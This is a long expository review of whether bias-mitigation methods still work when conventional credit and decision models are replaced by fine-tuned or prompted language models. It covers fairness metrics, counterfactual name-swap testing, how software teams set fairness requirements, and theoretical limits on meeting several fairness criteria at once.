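# Do Fairness Interventions Transfer to Fine-Tuned Large Language Models?

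## Fairness metrics, fine-tuning and the meanings of transfer

A fairness intervention, or bias mitigation, is a change that engineers make to a decision system so that it treats groups of people more equally. Most methods were developed for small statistical models that take a row of numbers and return a yes or no, such as whether to grant a loan, invite an applicant or admit a patient. Organisations now use large language models for some of these decisions. These models learn to predict the next word from vast amounts of text, and organisations then adapt them to their own tasks. An intervention transfers if it still reduces bias when the small model is replaced by an adapted language model.

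Suppose a bank's credit model recognised reliable payers at slightly different rates among men and women, and its engineers narrowed the gap by editing the training data to weaken the link between sex and repayment. The bank now wants to replace that model with a fine-tuned language model and keep the fix. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nearly this case on the records of 30,000 credit customers. The edit, a method called correlation tuning, cut the gap from 1.1 to 0.4 percentage points on average across four conventional models. After the same edit, the gap grew from 0.6 to 3.4 points on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that the researchers fine-tuned on the same kind of records. On Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, it shrank from 0.8 to 0.2 points.

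These gaps are small, each language-model figure comes from a single split of the data, and correlation tuning did help GPT-4o-mini on most of the study's other tasks, so the gaps don't show that the method is useless on language models. But the bank could not have predicted any of these outcomes from its old results.

### How a general-purpose model becomes a credit model

A language model consists of billions of numbers, its parameters, most of them arranged in large matrices. Researchers call the model before adaptation "upstream" and the adapted model in use "downstream". The three main ways to adapt a model differ in how much of the original they leave unchanged.

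Full fine-tuning continues the training on the bank's own records and lets every parameter move. That becomes impractical as models grow, according to *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025), a survey of the alternatives. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of extra ones. Its commonest form is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Let W be one of the model's matrices, with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W as it is and learns two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, where r is a small number. The adapted model then computes with

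W + BA

in place of W. As *EvoPref* (2026) sets out, this cuts the count of trainable numbers from d × k to (d + k) × r. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and r = 8, that means 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or 0.4%. *Parameter-Efficient Conciseness Adaptation* (2026) gives 0.1 to 0.6% as the usual range, and notes that BA merges into W once training ends, so the adapted model runs no slower than the original.

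LoRA is by far the most common PEFT method in practice. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) collected 49,982 PEFT configuration files from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of open models, and found that 48,007 used LoRA. They also studied three rarer methods. IA3 learns three vectors that scale signals inside each layer up or down. Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning learn a sequence of vectors that go before the user's text, like extra words with no dictionary meaning.

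Prompting does not change the model's parameters. The bank writes an instruction, turns each applicant's record into a line of text (such as "income is 40,000, age is 35") and asks for a decision. If the prompt also includes solved cases, this is called in-context learning. Li and colleagues used 16 such cases per prompt.

A model's behaviour can change even when its original parameters are frozen. If W associates certain first names with unreliability, that association remains under LoRA, but BA may strengthen or weaken it. Prompting also leaves the association intact, so only the wording of the prompt can keep it from affecting the decision. Full fine-tuning could erase it, but the usual objective of predicting who repays does not specifically encourage this. Even harmless training data can change fairness. Taraghi and colleagues tuned four models on ordinary conversations, producing 235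 variants, and found that fairness changed in many of them. It worsened more often with Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning than with LoRA or IA3.

### Measuring a gap

Software engineers test fairness like any other requirement, mostly by comparing two groups. Let A be the protected attribute, such as sex, race or age, on which the decision should not wrongly depend. A is 1 for the group that has historically done better and 0 for the other. Y = 1 means that a person is actually qualified, and Ŷ = 1 means that the model decides in their favour. The formulas below are the ones Li and colleagues use, with absolute values, so 0 means no gap.

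Statistical parity difference (SPD) compares the rates of favourable decisions and ignores qualification:

SPD = | P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) |

The other two metrics take qualification into account. Write TPR for the true-positive rate, the share of a group's qualified members whom the model approves, and FPR for the false-positive rate, the share of its unqualified members whom the model approves. Equal opportunity difference (EOD) and average odds difference (AOD) are then

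EOD = | TPR₀ − TPR₁ |

AOD = ½ ( | TPR₀ − TPR₁ | + | FPR₀ − FPR₁ | )

AOD and EOD both come from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), which defined "equalized odds" as the condition that the decision be independent of A given Y. For a yes-or-no decision, AOD is zero exactly when this condition holds, and EOD is zero exactly when it holds among the qualified, whether or not it holds among the unqualified.

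Here is a set of lending decisions with all the metrics worked out.

| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 60 | 40 |
| Qualified and approved | 48 | 28 |
| Unqualified and approved | 8 | 6 |
| Approval rate | 56/100 = 0.56 | 34/100 = 0.34 |
| True-positive rate | 48/60 = 0.80 | 28/40 = 0.70 |
| False-positive rate | 8/40 = 0.20 | 6/60 = 0.10 |

SPD is 0.56 − 0.34 = 0.22. EOD is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10. The false-positive rates also differ by 0.10, so AOD is 0.10. Some studies report the ratio of the approval rates, called disparate impact, rather than the difference. Here it is 0.34/0.56 = 0.61, well below the four-fifths that US employment regulators use as a rule of thumb.

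SPD is twice as large as EOD in this example partly because the two groups differ in how many members are qualified. Whether that difference justifies a gap in approvals is a moral and legal question, and anyone who chooses a metric implicitly takes a position on it. EOD and AOD also depend on Y being accurate. A bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid, so its earlier decisions affect its record of who was "qualified".

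None of these numbers reveals whether the model would have treated a given applicant differently under another name. For that there is the counterfactual test: change only the signal of the protected attribute, leave everything else alone, and see whether the decision changes. An early formal version for text, in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018), swapped identity words such as "gay" and "straight" within a sentence. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, apply the idea to decisions, for instance by changing "James Smith" to "Jamal Washington" on an otherwise identical application. If f(x) is the decision on case x, and x′ is the same case after the swap, the flip rate over N cases is

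FR = (1/N) Σ 1[ f(xᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ′) ]

where the bracketed term counts 1 if the decision changed and 0 if it did not. A flip rate needs a baseline, since language models can change an answer for trivial reasons. Basu and Chakraborty estimated theirs at about 5%, from pairs that differed only in punctuation or a synonym.

A model's flip rate and group gap can differ widely. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) had five language models rate the urgency of emergency patients before and after swapping each patient's sex and first name. Mistral-Small-3.2 changed its rating in 12.7% of pairs, but the shares of women and men it rated as urgent differed by only 0.002 because the flips went both ways in nearly equal numbers. Conversely, a model that never reads names or sex can have a flip rate of zero and a large SPD if it relies on income and income differs between the groups.

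### Where an intervention acts

*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, sorts interventions by the stage at which they enter: the inputs, the training, the running model or the finished output. It counts training data and prompts together as inputs. For questions of transfer they are better kept apart, since new training data changes the model's parameters and a new prompt does not. That leaves five families, here with a typical method from each:

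- Training data: reweighting gives each combination of group and outcome its own weight, so that a rare combination, such as women with a record of repayment, counts for more.
- Training objective: adversarial debiasing trains a second model to guess the protected attribute from the first model's predictions, and penalises the first model when the guess succeeds.
- Prompt: an instruction to disregard demographics, a balanced set of solved cases or the removal of names changes only the text that the model reads.
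- Internal activations: projection finds the direction in the model's internal vectors that separates, say, "he is" from "she is", and subtracts that component while the model runs.
- Outputs: reject-option classification takes the cases nearest the decision threshold and tends to give the disadvantaged group the favourable answer and the other group the unfavourable one.

For the projection method, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, collect the differences between the model's vectors for several such pairs of phrases and take their main direction, v. They then replace each internal vector h with h − α · proj(h), where proj(h) is the part of h that lies along v. They set α = 1, which removes that part entirely.

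The bank cannot use some of these methods with its new model. If it only prompts the model, it has no training set for correlation tuning to edit. If it rents the model through a vendor's interface, it cannot access the activations and can rarely change the training objective. Output corrections seem more portable because they require only the model's answers, but reject-option classification also requires information about which cases were close, which a yes-or-no answer does not provide.

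Even where correlation tuning can be applied to a language model, it may influence less of what the model has learned. The old credit model learned only from the bank's table, so correcting the table affected everything it learned. The language model had already learned from a large body of text before it was trained on the table, and correlation tuning affects only this last and smallest part of its training. This is a plausible reason for the mixed results in the bank's case, though Li and colleagues did not test it.

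### Five senses of transfer

A claim that an intervention "transfers" may mean that it still works after a change of model, task, domain, protected attribute or measurement. An intervention can fail to transfer in any one of these senses while transferring in the others.

The bank first needs transfer across models. Young and Matthews's triage study used the same patients throughout and gave every model the same instruction to judge by clinical severity and not let demographics influence its judgment. DeepSeek-V3.1's flip rate barely moved, from 12.0% to 11.3%. Mistral-Small-3.2's rose from 12.7% to 34.3%, and GPT-4.1-Nano's from 9.9% to 38.1%. None of these is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the rates may be out of date, but a prompt whose effect varies this much between models is a poor candidate for reuse without a test.

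A task is what the model has to do with its input, such as classify, rank or complete it. BiasEdit, a method that trains small auxiliary networks to rewrite some of a model's parameters, was first shown to work on stereotypes within a single sentence. Chand and colleagues tested it on a format in which the model compares possible next sentences. It lowered the preference for stereotypes in 72.5% of runs, the highest share among the four methods they compared. Its effects also varied far more than those of the other three, which they attributed partly to the new format. However, they edited the same relative layer in every model without searching for the best one, which may explain some of the variation.

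The domain is the field to which the decision belongs, and it can change while the task stays the same. Domain seems to matter for chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out its reasoning before it answers. Young and Matthews cite earlier work in which it reduced gender bias on general reasoning problems. In their own triage test, it raised the flip rate in four of five models, including from 12.0% to 57.5% in DeepSeek-V3.1. The earlier work also used different measures, so the change in domain is only one possible explanation for the different results.

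A change of domain can also alter what counts as fair. Equal approval rates for young and old may be a sensible aim in lending, but equal rates of urgent treatment for 20-year-olds and 80-year-olds would not make sense. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) describes the "portability trap", a term from Selbst and colleagues (2019) for the error of reusing a solution in a social setting it was not designed for. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) reports that practitioners who tried ready-made fairness toolkits found them hard to fit to their own systems.

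The usual hope is that a model that has learned to be fair about one protected attribute will be fairer about the others. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about gender, with the unbiased answer marked as the better one. They then tested the models on nine attributes, and overall accuracy rose for every attribute. But half of the questions give too little information to answer, so the correct choice is "unknown". On those questions, accuracy about physical appearance fell in all three models.

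The mechanism is easier to see in tabular data. *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (2023) points out that a method which balances the data for one attribute can unbalance it for another. If the bank adds synthetic records of women who repaid, and models them on customers who happen to be young, it also changes the age pattern in its data. The study found less of this harm when the two attributes were more positively correlated.

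Transfer across measurements can fail even when nothing else changes. Suppose the bank in the lending table closes the approval gap by approving 22 more people from group 0: the 12 qualified applicants it had turned down and 10 unqualified ones. Both groups then have an approval rate of 0.56, so SPD is 0. But the true-positive rate in group 0 rises to 40/40 = 1.00, against 0.80 in group 1, so EOD doubles from 0.10 to 0.20. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in real data when they applied adversarial debiasing to income prediction. SPD between the sexes fell from 0.181 to 0.048, while EOD rose from 0.096 to 0.218. When the groups differ in their share of qualified people, an imperfect model generally cannot satisfy every criterion at once.

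Intrinsic and extrinsic bias differ even more. Researchers measure intrinsic bias in a model's representations or word predictions, and extrinsic bias in its behaviour on a task. Basu and Chakraborty note that a model could associate "nurse" with "female" and still make even-handed hiring recommendations, or could pass a word-association test but change its recommendation depending on the applicant's name.

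Some fairness metrics tend to change together. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) applied 17 methods to 56 combinations of eight tasks and seven conventional models. Changes in AOD and EOD were positively correlated in all 56, as expected, since EOD is half of AOD's formula. Changes in SPD and EOD were positively correlated in only 34. A bank that has lowered AOD can therefore be fairly confident that EOD has fallen too, at least for conventional models, but lowering SPD doesn't justify the same confidence.

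Success in one sense of transfer is weak evidence of success in the others, because an intervention blocks a particular route from the protected attribute to the decision, at a particular point in a particular system. Another model may have learned a different route, and another attribute may have its own. A new metric measures a different effect of blocking the same route. The problem is not specific to language models. In Chen and colleagues' study, which included no language models, the methods significantly improved fairness in 46% of cases on average across four metrics, and the outcome depended on the task, the model, the protected attribute and the metric.

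The bank has a new model, has turned the applicant's record into a line of text, and may well adopt a new test too. If the gap widens, the bank won't know which change caused it unless it varies them one at a time. Whether its fix appears to work also depends on the metric. In Li and colleagues' credit data, correlation tuning raised GPT-4o-mini's EOD from 0.006 to 0.034 but lowered its SPD from 0.013 to 0.008.

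## How software engineers define and measure fairness

The bank's correlation tuning improved GPT-4o-mini's results on one metric and worsened them on another. Someone therefore has to decide which metric counts and how large a gap is too large before judging whether a fix has transferred. Software engineers call the written form of that decision a fairness requirement. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos, 2025) defines it as an explicit, verifiable, context-specific statement of how a system should treat people equitably. Researchers have written a lot about how to check these requirements but very little about how teams arrive at them. Many of the teams that researchers have interviewed never write down a fairness requirement.

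### Fairness as a property to test

Software engineers distinguish what a system does, such as granting loans, from how well it does it, such as how quickly or securely. They treat fairness as a quality of the second kind, which they can specify, measure and test, so a failure of fairness counts as a defect like any other. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues, 2025) uses "fairness bug" to mean a flaw that makes a system's behaviour depart from its fairness conditions. The flaw may lie in the training data, the model or the ordinary code around it. Under this definition, even a model with a very large gap in its results between men and women has no fairness bug until someone has stated a condition that the gap violates.

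*Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) examined 45 literature reviews from software engineering. All 45 define fairness as the absence of discrimination in how a system distributes its results. Nineteen also treat it as a formal, mathematical or statistical property, and 19, some of them the same reviews, also require the decision process to be impartial and consistent. Every review covers fairness between groups and 38 cover fairness between similar individuals, but only seven cover intersectional fairness, which concerns groups defined by a combination of traits, such as older women. Thirty-nine discuss ways to change the algorithm or model, but only two discuss how to find out what the fairness requirements should be. Several reviews may draw on the same much-cited experiment, so these counts are a better guide to what the field discusses than to how much work it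 has done.

*Software Fairness Debt* (De Souza Santos, Fronchetti and colleagues, 2024), an earlier mapping of individual papers, found a similar imbalance. It searched leading software engineering conferences and journals and found 39 studies of fairness from 2017 to 2023, 22 of them about testing. Fifteen studies gave no concrete example of the discrimination they were meant to prevent, and the paper interprets this as a sign that the technical work had become disconnected from its social purpose.

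The same authors proposed the term "fairness debt", by analogy with technical debt, the extra work that developers face later because they took a shortcut now. Technical debt has a principal, the cost of removing the shortcut, and interest, the penalty for leaving it in place. Suppose the bank launches its credit model without enough records of young borrowers. The principal is the cost of collecting those records and retraining. The interest includes the harm to reliable young applicants whom the bank turns down in the meantime. Because this harm falls on the applicants, fairness debt can grow for years without affecting the developers, whereas technical debt makes their own daily work harder. The metaphor is useful for arguing with a project manager, but it isn't yet a measure, since its authors leave quantifying the debt to future work.

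### From a vague requirement to a failed build

De Souza Santos and colleagues list eight steps of fairness testing from the research literature. Engineers state the fairness conditions, choose an oracle (a rule that decides whether an output violates a condition), obtain test inputs and run them. They then judge whether the tests would catch the bugs that matter, report the bugs, repair them and monitor the system after release.

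The first step is the hardest. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, quote a specimen requirement under which a loan system must "ensure that applicants are treated fairly regardless of their financial background". They object that it leaves developers unsure what to measure. It also seems to forbid the system's purpose, because a lender is supposed to look at an applicant's finances, and the same paper counts income and credit score as legitimate grounds for a decision. So the bank's engineers have to go back to whoever wrote the sentence and ask what that person was afraid of. Say the answer is that women with sound finances might lose out to men. The team could then write two conditions, with numbers invented here for illustration:

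- Changing a typical man's first name to a typical woman's, and nothing else, changes the decision at most 1 percentage point more often than a harmless change of formatting does.
- Among people known to have repaid, the approval rates of women and men differ by at most 0.05. This is a limit on EOD.

For the first condition, the protected attribute is sex, signalled by first name. Names also hint at age, class and ethnicity, so the team should use many matched pairs of names. The team takes 2,000 past applications and makes three versions of each, one with a man's name, one with a woman's name, and one with the man's name and a trivial layout change. Careless swaps produce unrealistic applicants, such as a man whose file mentions his pregnancy, and de Souza Santos and colleagues warn that such cases lead to false alarms.

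When the team then runs the model, it can answer the same prompt differently each time, depending partly on its "temperature", a setting that controls how random its output is. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), an audit of GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B with paired prompts, used a low temperature of 0.2 but did not fix the random seed, in order to match realistic use. That is sensible for an audit, but an automatic test run this way could pass one day and fail the next with no change to the code. Running each version several times reduces the problem.

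Suppose the name swap changes 70 of the 2,000 decisions (3.5%) and the layout change alters 40 (2%). The excess is 1.5 points, so the model fails. If 50 of the 70 flips went against the woman's name and 20 against the man's, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven less than once in a thousand tries. An even split would leave no gap in approval rates, but the model would still fail. Young and Matthews's triage study found a nearly even split.

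Teams usually run such tests as part of the "build", the automatic assembly of each new version of the software, and do not release a version that fails. Any change to the prompt, the training data or the underlying model triggers the tests again, so the bank can keep its requirement when it replaces its credit model, even if it has to discard its intervention. It must still compare the two models carefully, because an old model that did not take names as input passes the name test automatically, and only the EOD condition is a meaningful test of both.

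Measuring EOD precisely takes a large test set. With 400 reliable payers of each sex and approval rates near 0.8, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 0.055, which is wider than the tolerance. To reduce the margin to 0.02, the bank would need about 3,100 of each. The mix of people in the test set also matters. Li and colleagues found that methods based on language models can look fair on a balanced test set and much less fair on one that follows real-world proportions. Testing more attributes makes false alarms more likely. If the bank ran separate tests on 13 attributes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would have a roughly even chance of at least one per build.

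The procedure gives no basis for the tolerance of 0.05. Technical standards offer more guidance on process than on choosing a tolerance. IEEE 7003-2024 sets out how an organisation should consider bias throughout a system's life. ISO/IEC TR 24027, a 2021 technical report, describes sources of bias and ways to measure it, and ISO/IEC TS 12791, from 2024, covers how to treat unwanted bias in classification and regression. None of them gives a universal limit for EOD. De Souza Santos and colleagues say that the threshold depends heavily on context, so a tolerance that suits credit card decisions may be wrong for an emergency ward.

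### What teams report doing

Boufaied and colleagues give the fullest account of practice. They interviewed 26 people working on AI systems, for an average of 45 minutes each. The interviewees' projects ran in 23 countries, so most countries are represented by only one or two people. The invitations did not mention fairness, to avoid attracting only those who already cared about it.

Responsibility for fairness is spread across several roles. De Souza Santos and colleagues interviewed 22 people on four projects at one South American software company. They had planned to concentrate on testers, but widened the group when they found that data scientists, programmers and designers were running checks of their own. When asked who interprets fairness requirements, nine participants pointed to technical or domain experts, seven to mixed teams that might include testers, designers and clients, and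 four to management. One data scientist described meeting the finance department and agreeing to leave disability out of a model.

Fairness concerns tend to start with the data. When Boufaied and colleagues asked participants for an example from the early stages of a project, eight described imbalanced or mislabelled data, four described over- or under-represented groups, and one described missing regions. An engineer in Ecuador reported that a recognition model kept making mistakes on Black people there because its American training data did not match the local population. Because the question asked for an early example, these answers don't show whether most of the participants' problems arose early or later.

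Software engineers mostly turn fairness concerns into requirements informally. Ten participants derived requirements by looking at the data and reacting to what they saw. Three wrote measurable fairness goals into project documents, and two relied on stakeholders or experts. Eleven kept some record on a shared platform such as Jira or Google Docs, and ten had no official record. Those without an official record will struggle with transfer in particular, because a team that never wrote down what its old model had to satisfy cannot check whether the new one satisfies it.

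Checks for fairness are even weaker. The paper gives two inconsistent sets of counts, but in both, at most three of the 26 used an explicit fairness metric. The others used an ad hoc check, a general measure of performance or no metric at all. One researcher said that a model is fair if its accuracy exceeds 80%. The lending example in the previous section passes that test, because its decisions are right for 80% of group 1 and 82% of group 0, even though its SPD is 0.22.

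Most participants also put other goals ahead of fairness, which one called "a cherry on top of the cake". When they weighed performance, usability and deadlines, 16 left fairness out, six treated it as negotiable and four put it first. Sixteen put new features ahead of fairness.

Much of the formal fairness practice in the study comes from one participant, a data science manager. This manager's team included fairness in its sprint planning templates, broke results down by gender, age and region, and used Fairlearn, a Microsoft toolkit, to compare several metrics. Even on this team, which had the tools and knowledge, the manager said fairness would lose priority unless someone had explicitly framed it as a product requirement.

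These findings are all self-reported, and nobody observed the teams at work. People like to sound responsible about fairness, and the interviewers explained the concept to participants who did not know it before questioning them further. Both should lead participants to overstate their attention to fairness, so the low figures for metrics and priorities are more believable than high ones would have been. The figures are not estimates for the industry, because most participants worked in teams of four to 12 and the sample did not cover large companies with dedicated responsible-AI departments.

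At the South American company, too, testing was largely ad hoc, and people complained of too little time and too few suitable tools. Tools do exist, though, and *From Literature to Practice* (2024) set out to assess 41 of them for industrial use. A lack of expertise may be part of the difficulty. *Bita* (2025) notes that many testers lack the machine learning knowledge needed for fairness testing, and presents a conversational assistant that points out possible concerns, reviews test plans and drafts briefs for exploratory tests.

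Published guidance emphasises different topics from the research, but both give little attention to requirements. Nguyen and colleagues searched the "grey" literature, meaning blog posts, reports and technical articles outside academic publishing, and extracted 686 relevant passages from 65 sources. Of the passages about managing fairness during development, 55 concerned model training and bias mitigation, 31 monitoring and evaluation, 30 data, 14 requirements and policy principles, and nine testing. Testing, the most common topic in the academic papers, therefore ranks last among the five leading themes in the guidance. These counts measure what people publish, and a blog post that recommends reweighting is no evidence that its author's company does it. Long documents also contribute more passages than short ones.

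The agreement among these studies is also less independent than it looks, because Ronnie de Souza Santos of the University of Calgary co-wrote both interview studies, both literature reviews and the grey-literature study. Holstein and colleagues (2019), cited by Boufaied and colleagues, provide some outside support. They combined interviews with a survey of 267 practitioners and also found that researchers concentrated on algorithms while practitioners worried about collecting data.

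### An experiment on who sets the priorities

If requirements emerge from conversation, it may matter who takes part. In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) tested this with 54 software engineering and computer science students, paired at random. Each pair received 24 "user stories" for a fictional bank's AI loan system. User stories are short descriptions of desired features, and many teams use them as requirements. Eight of the stories promoted fairness, eight put it at risk (for example, by having the system flag applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for additional scrutiny), and eight were neutral. The pairs scored each story from 1 (do not implement) to 4 (high priority) and gave their reasons.

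Afterwards the students filled in anonymous demographic forms. The researchers compared 13 pairs in which at least one member identified as LGBTQIA+ with 14 pairs in which both were heterosexual.

| Average number of stories per pair | LGBTQ-diverse | Non-diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Fair stories given top priority (of 8) | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Risky stories rejected (of 8) | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Risky stories given a middle score (of 8) | 1.31 | 2.29 |
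| Sum of the first two rows (of 16) | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Fair stories rejected plus risky stories given top priority (of 16) | 2.15 | 2.29 |

The diverse pairs rejected about one more risky story each, while the other pairs gave top priority to more of the fair ones. Magalhães and colleagues add the two counts together and conclude that the diverse pairs were more aligned with fairness, but the combined difference is less than half a story out of 16. By subtraction, both groups gave top priority to about one and a half risky stories, so the diverse pairs were not noticeably better at keeping these stories from the top of the list. They mainly rejected more of the risky stories that the other pairs ranked in the middle. That could still matter in a real project, because a feature with a middling score may well get built.

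The study's design cannot fully support the claim in its title. The researchers ran no significance test, and they chose to analyse sexual orientation only after the task, because it divided the pairs into groups of similar size. They had reasons for asking about it late, mainly the students' privacy, but the form covered several other dimensions, and a difference of this size on one of them could easily be luck. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of a mixed pair from the views of its individual members. The written reasons do suggest a difference, since the diverse pairs wrote more about inclusion and the others more about balancing profit and social concerns. The study is best read as a pilot for a larger one with professional teams.

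### Teams that build on language models

Most of the research definitions of fairness assume a decision with two possible answers, but teams that work with language models often have no such decision to test. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) reports interviews with 19 practitioners who build on existing models through prompts and product integration. Six worked on retrieval and question answering, four on dialogue, three on summarisation, two on generating content, and three on evaluation or governance. Only one worked on classification, where SPD and EOD apply without adaptation. The study was about evaluation in general, and its participants had to judge qualities that are often hard to define even without considering fairness.

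One way around this is to compare paired outputs directly. A specialist in Boufaied and colleagues' study gave a chatbot the same query in test cases for Christians and Muslims, and called it fair if the results were equal. This is a small counterfactual test, though someone still has to decide when two paragraphs of text are equal. The same specialist described rephrasing queries many times and picking the versions where the chatbot reacted least to sensitive attributes. This is a reasonable way to find a better prompt, but it is misleading as evidence of fairness unless the team then tests the chosen wording on new cases. If 20 wordings all have a true flip rate of 5% and the team tries each on 100 pairs, the best one will typically show a rate of 1 or 2% by luck.

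*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) describes a test for systems that grade call-centre staff, covering 18 language models and 3,000 real transcripts. The test varies 13 dimensions, grouped under the worker's identity, contextual cues and behavioural style. It measures the flip rate, which is how often the verdict changes, and, because scores are easier to compare than free text, the average change in the score. The second measure can reveal a worker losing a few points for an irrelevant reason even when the verdict stays the same. The dimensions go well beyond the usual sex, race and age, and designing such a test depends heavily on knowing the workplace.

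### Where research and practice disagree

Of the 26 participants in Boufaied and colleagues' study, twelve defined fairness in terms of data quality and outcomes, often as balanced data. Ten defined it in terms of the model's behaviour, and four in terms of ethics and responsible operation. Participants often used "balance" differently from researchers. One gave the example of a medical data set with more patients than healthy people, and another's fairness requirement was that a model predict traffic consistently across types of road. These are sound engineering concerns, but they need not involve a protected attribute. For example, a loan data set with 500 people who repaid and 500 who defaulted is balanced in this sense even if every woman in it defaulted.

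Scholars outside engineering object to the research definition for a different reason. Valença and de Souza Santos also reviewed 25 papers from law, sociology, communication and related fields, and 23 of them treat fairness as a product of history and power. On that view, a lending model with an EOD of zero could still be unjust, for example because past discrimination has left one group with less to borrow against. Seven of the papers argue that some technologies, such as surveillance systems, cannot be made fair and that people should refuse to build them. The contrast with engineers is partly a result of how the papers were selected, because one inclusion criterion was that a paper criticised engineers' approaches. The objection's validity does not depend on that selection, though, and changing the tolerance would not resolve it.

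The practitioners' definition is the more immediate problem for transfer. A team that equates fairness with well-prepared data will stop checking once the data looks sound. In Li and colleagues' credit test, such a team would have approved the same edit to the training records for the old models and for GPT-4o-mini without comparing the resulting decisions, so it would have missed any difference between them.

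## What theory predicts when a correction meets new data

A team can close the gap between groups in a model's decisions and still see a gap when it uses the same model on different applicants. This can happen because some fairness metrics depend on how many people in each group are qualified, which the model does not control. It can also happen because engineers fit a correction to one population's scores, so the correction can overshoot in another population.

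### Gaps that follow the base rate

Call the share of a group that is actually qualified its base rate, π. Everyone the model approves is either a qualified person it recognised or an unqualified person it let through, so

approval rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR = FPR + π × (TPR − FPR)

Say the bank's model has a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 in both groups. EOD and AOD are then zero. Subtracting one group's approval rate from the other's cancels the first term and leaves

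SPD = 0.7 × | π₁ − π₀ |

In a region where half of each group is qualified, both approval rates are 0.45 and SPD is 0. In a region where 50% of one group and 30% of the other are qualified, the approval rates are 0.45 and 0.31, and SPD is 0.14. If SPD must stay below 0.05, the bank would pass in the first region and fail in the second without having changed anything.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove a general version in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*. They assume that base rates change, and may change by different amounts in each group, but that the mix of features stays the same among each group's qualified members and among its unqualified members. EOD and AOD then stay the same. SPD can be zero both before and after the change only if the model is no better than chance or the effects of the two base-rate changes on SPD happen to cancel. When TPR − FPR is the same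 in both groups, as it is here, they cancel only if both base rates move by the same amount.

Under the same assumption, the bank can estimate its new gap before it knows who will repay. If the model approves 38% of a group in the new region, and the old error rates still hold, that group's base rate must be (0.38 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 0.4. Asiaee and Aryan use such estimates to reset each group's threshold. In a simulation where two groups swapped base rates of 0.3 and 0.5, this cut SPD from 0.106 to 0.020 and lowered accuracy by about two points. But it also raised the gap in error rates, which had not needed correcting, from 0.029 to about 0.15. The method also requires the group membership of every new applicant, which a lender may not have.

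### Thresholds fitted to old scores

After a correction, EOD (the gap between two groups' true-positive rates) is guaranteed to stay the same on new data only if the scores of qualified people in each group keep the same distribution. Suppose that qualified members of group A score 0.6 on average and those of group B score 0.5, and that both groups' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. With a single threshold of 0.6, the model approves 50% of the qualified people in group A but only 16% of those in group B. Lowering group B's threshold to 0.5 raises its true-positive rate to 50%, which brings EOD to 0.

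In the new domain, qualified members of group B score 0.6 on average, perhaps because their records are more complete. Their threshold is now one standard deviation below that average, so the model approves 84% of them, compared with 50% in group A. EOD is 0.34, as large as the original gap but in the opposite direction. Without the correction, both approval rates would have been 50%, so the correction causes the whole gap.

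Replacing the model has the same effect even if the applicants stay the same, because the new model gives them new scores. Engineers can see a threshold and refit it. An edit to the training data also compensates for a gap of a particular size and direction, but nobody can determine that size from the edited data.

### Criteria that cannot hold together

No amount of refitting will satisfy every reasonable criterion in most domains. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider scores that estimate a probability, and three conditions on them:

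- Calibration within groups: among people with a score of 0.7, 70% turn out to be positive cases, in each group separately.
- Balance for the positive class: people who are in fact positive cases have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: the same holds for people who are in fact negative cases.

The three conditions provably cannot all hold unless prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, whether an algorithm or a person assigns the scores. Even approximate versions of the conditions require something close to one of these two cases.

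Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a version for yes-or-no decisions. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of people with a positive prediction who really are positive cases, and let FNR be 1 − TPR. Then in any group

FPR = π / (1 − π) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) but different base rates, an imperfect model cannot also give them the same false-positive rate (FPR) and false-negative rate (FNR). Chouldechova's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If PPV and FNR were equal for both groups, the FPR for Black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times the FPR for white defendants.

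Error rates are equal in the lending example, so the inequality appears in PPV. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, 89% of approved applicants in one group are qualified, but only 77% in the other. In the region with equal base rates, the same model satisfied all these yes-or-no criteria. A bank that tested only there would not have had to choose between them until it entered the second region.

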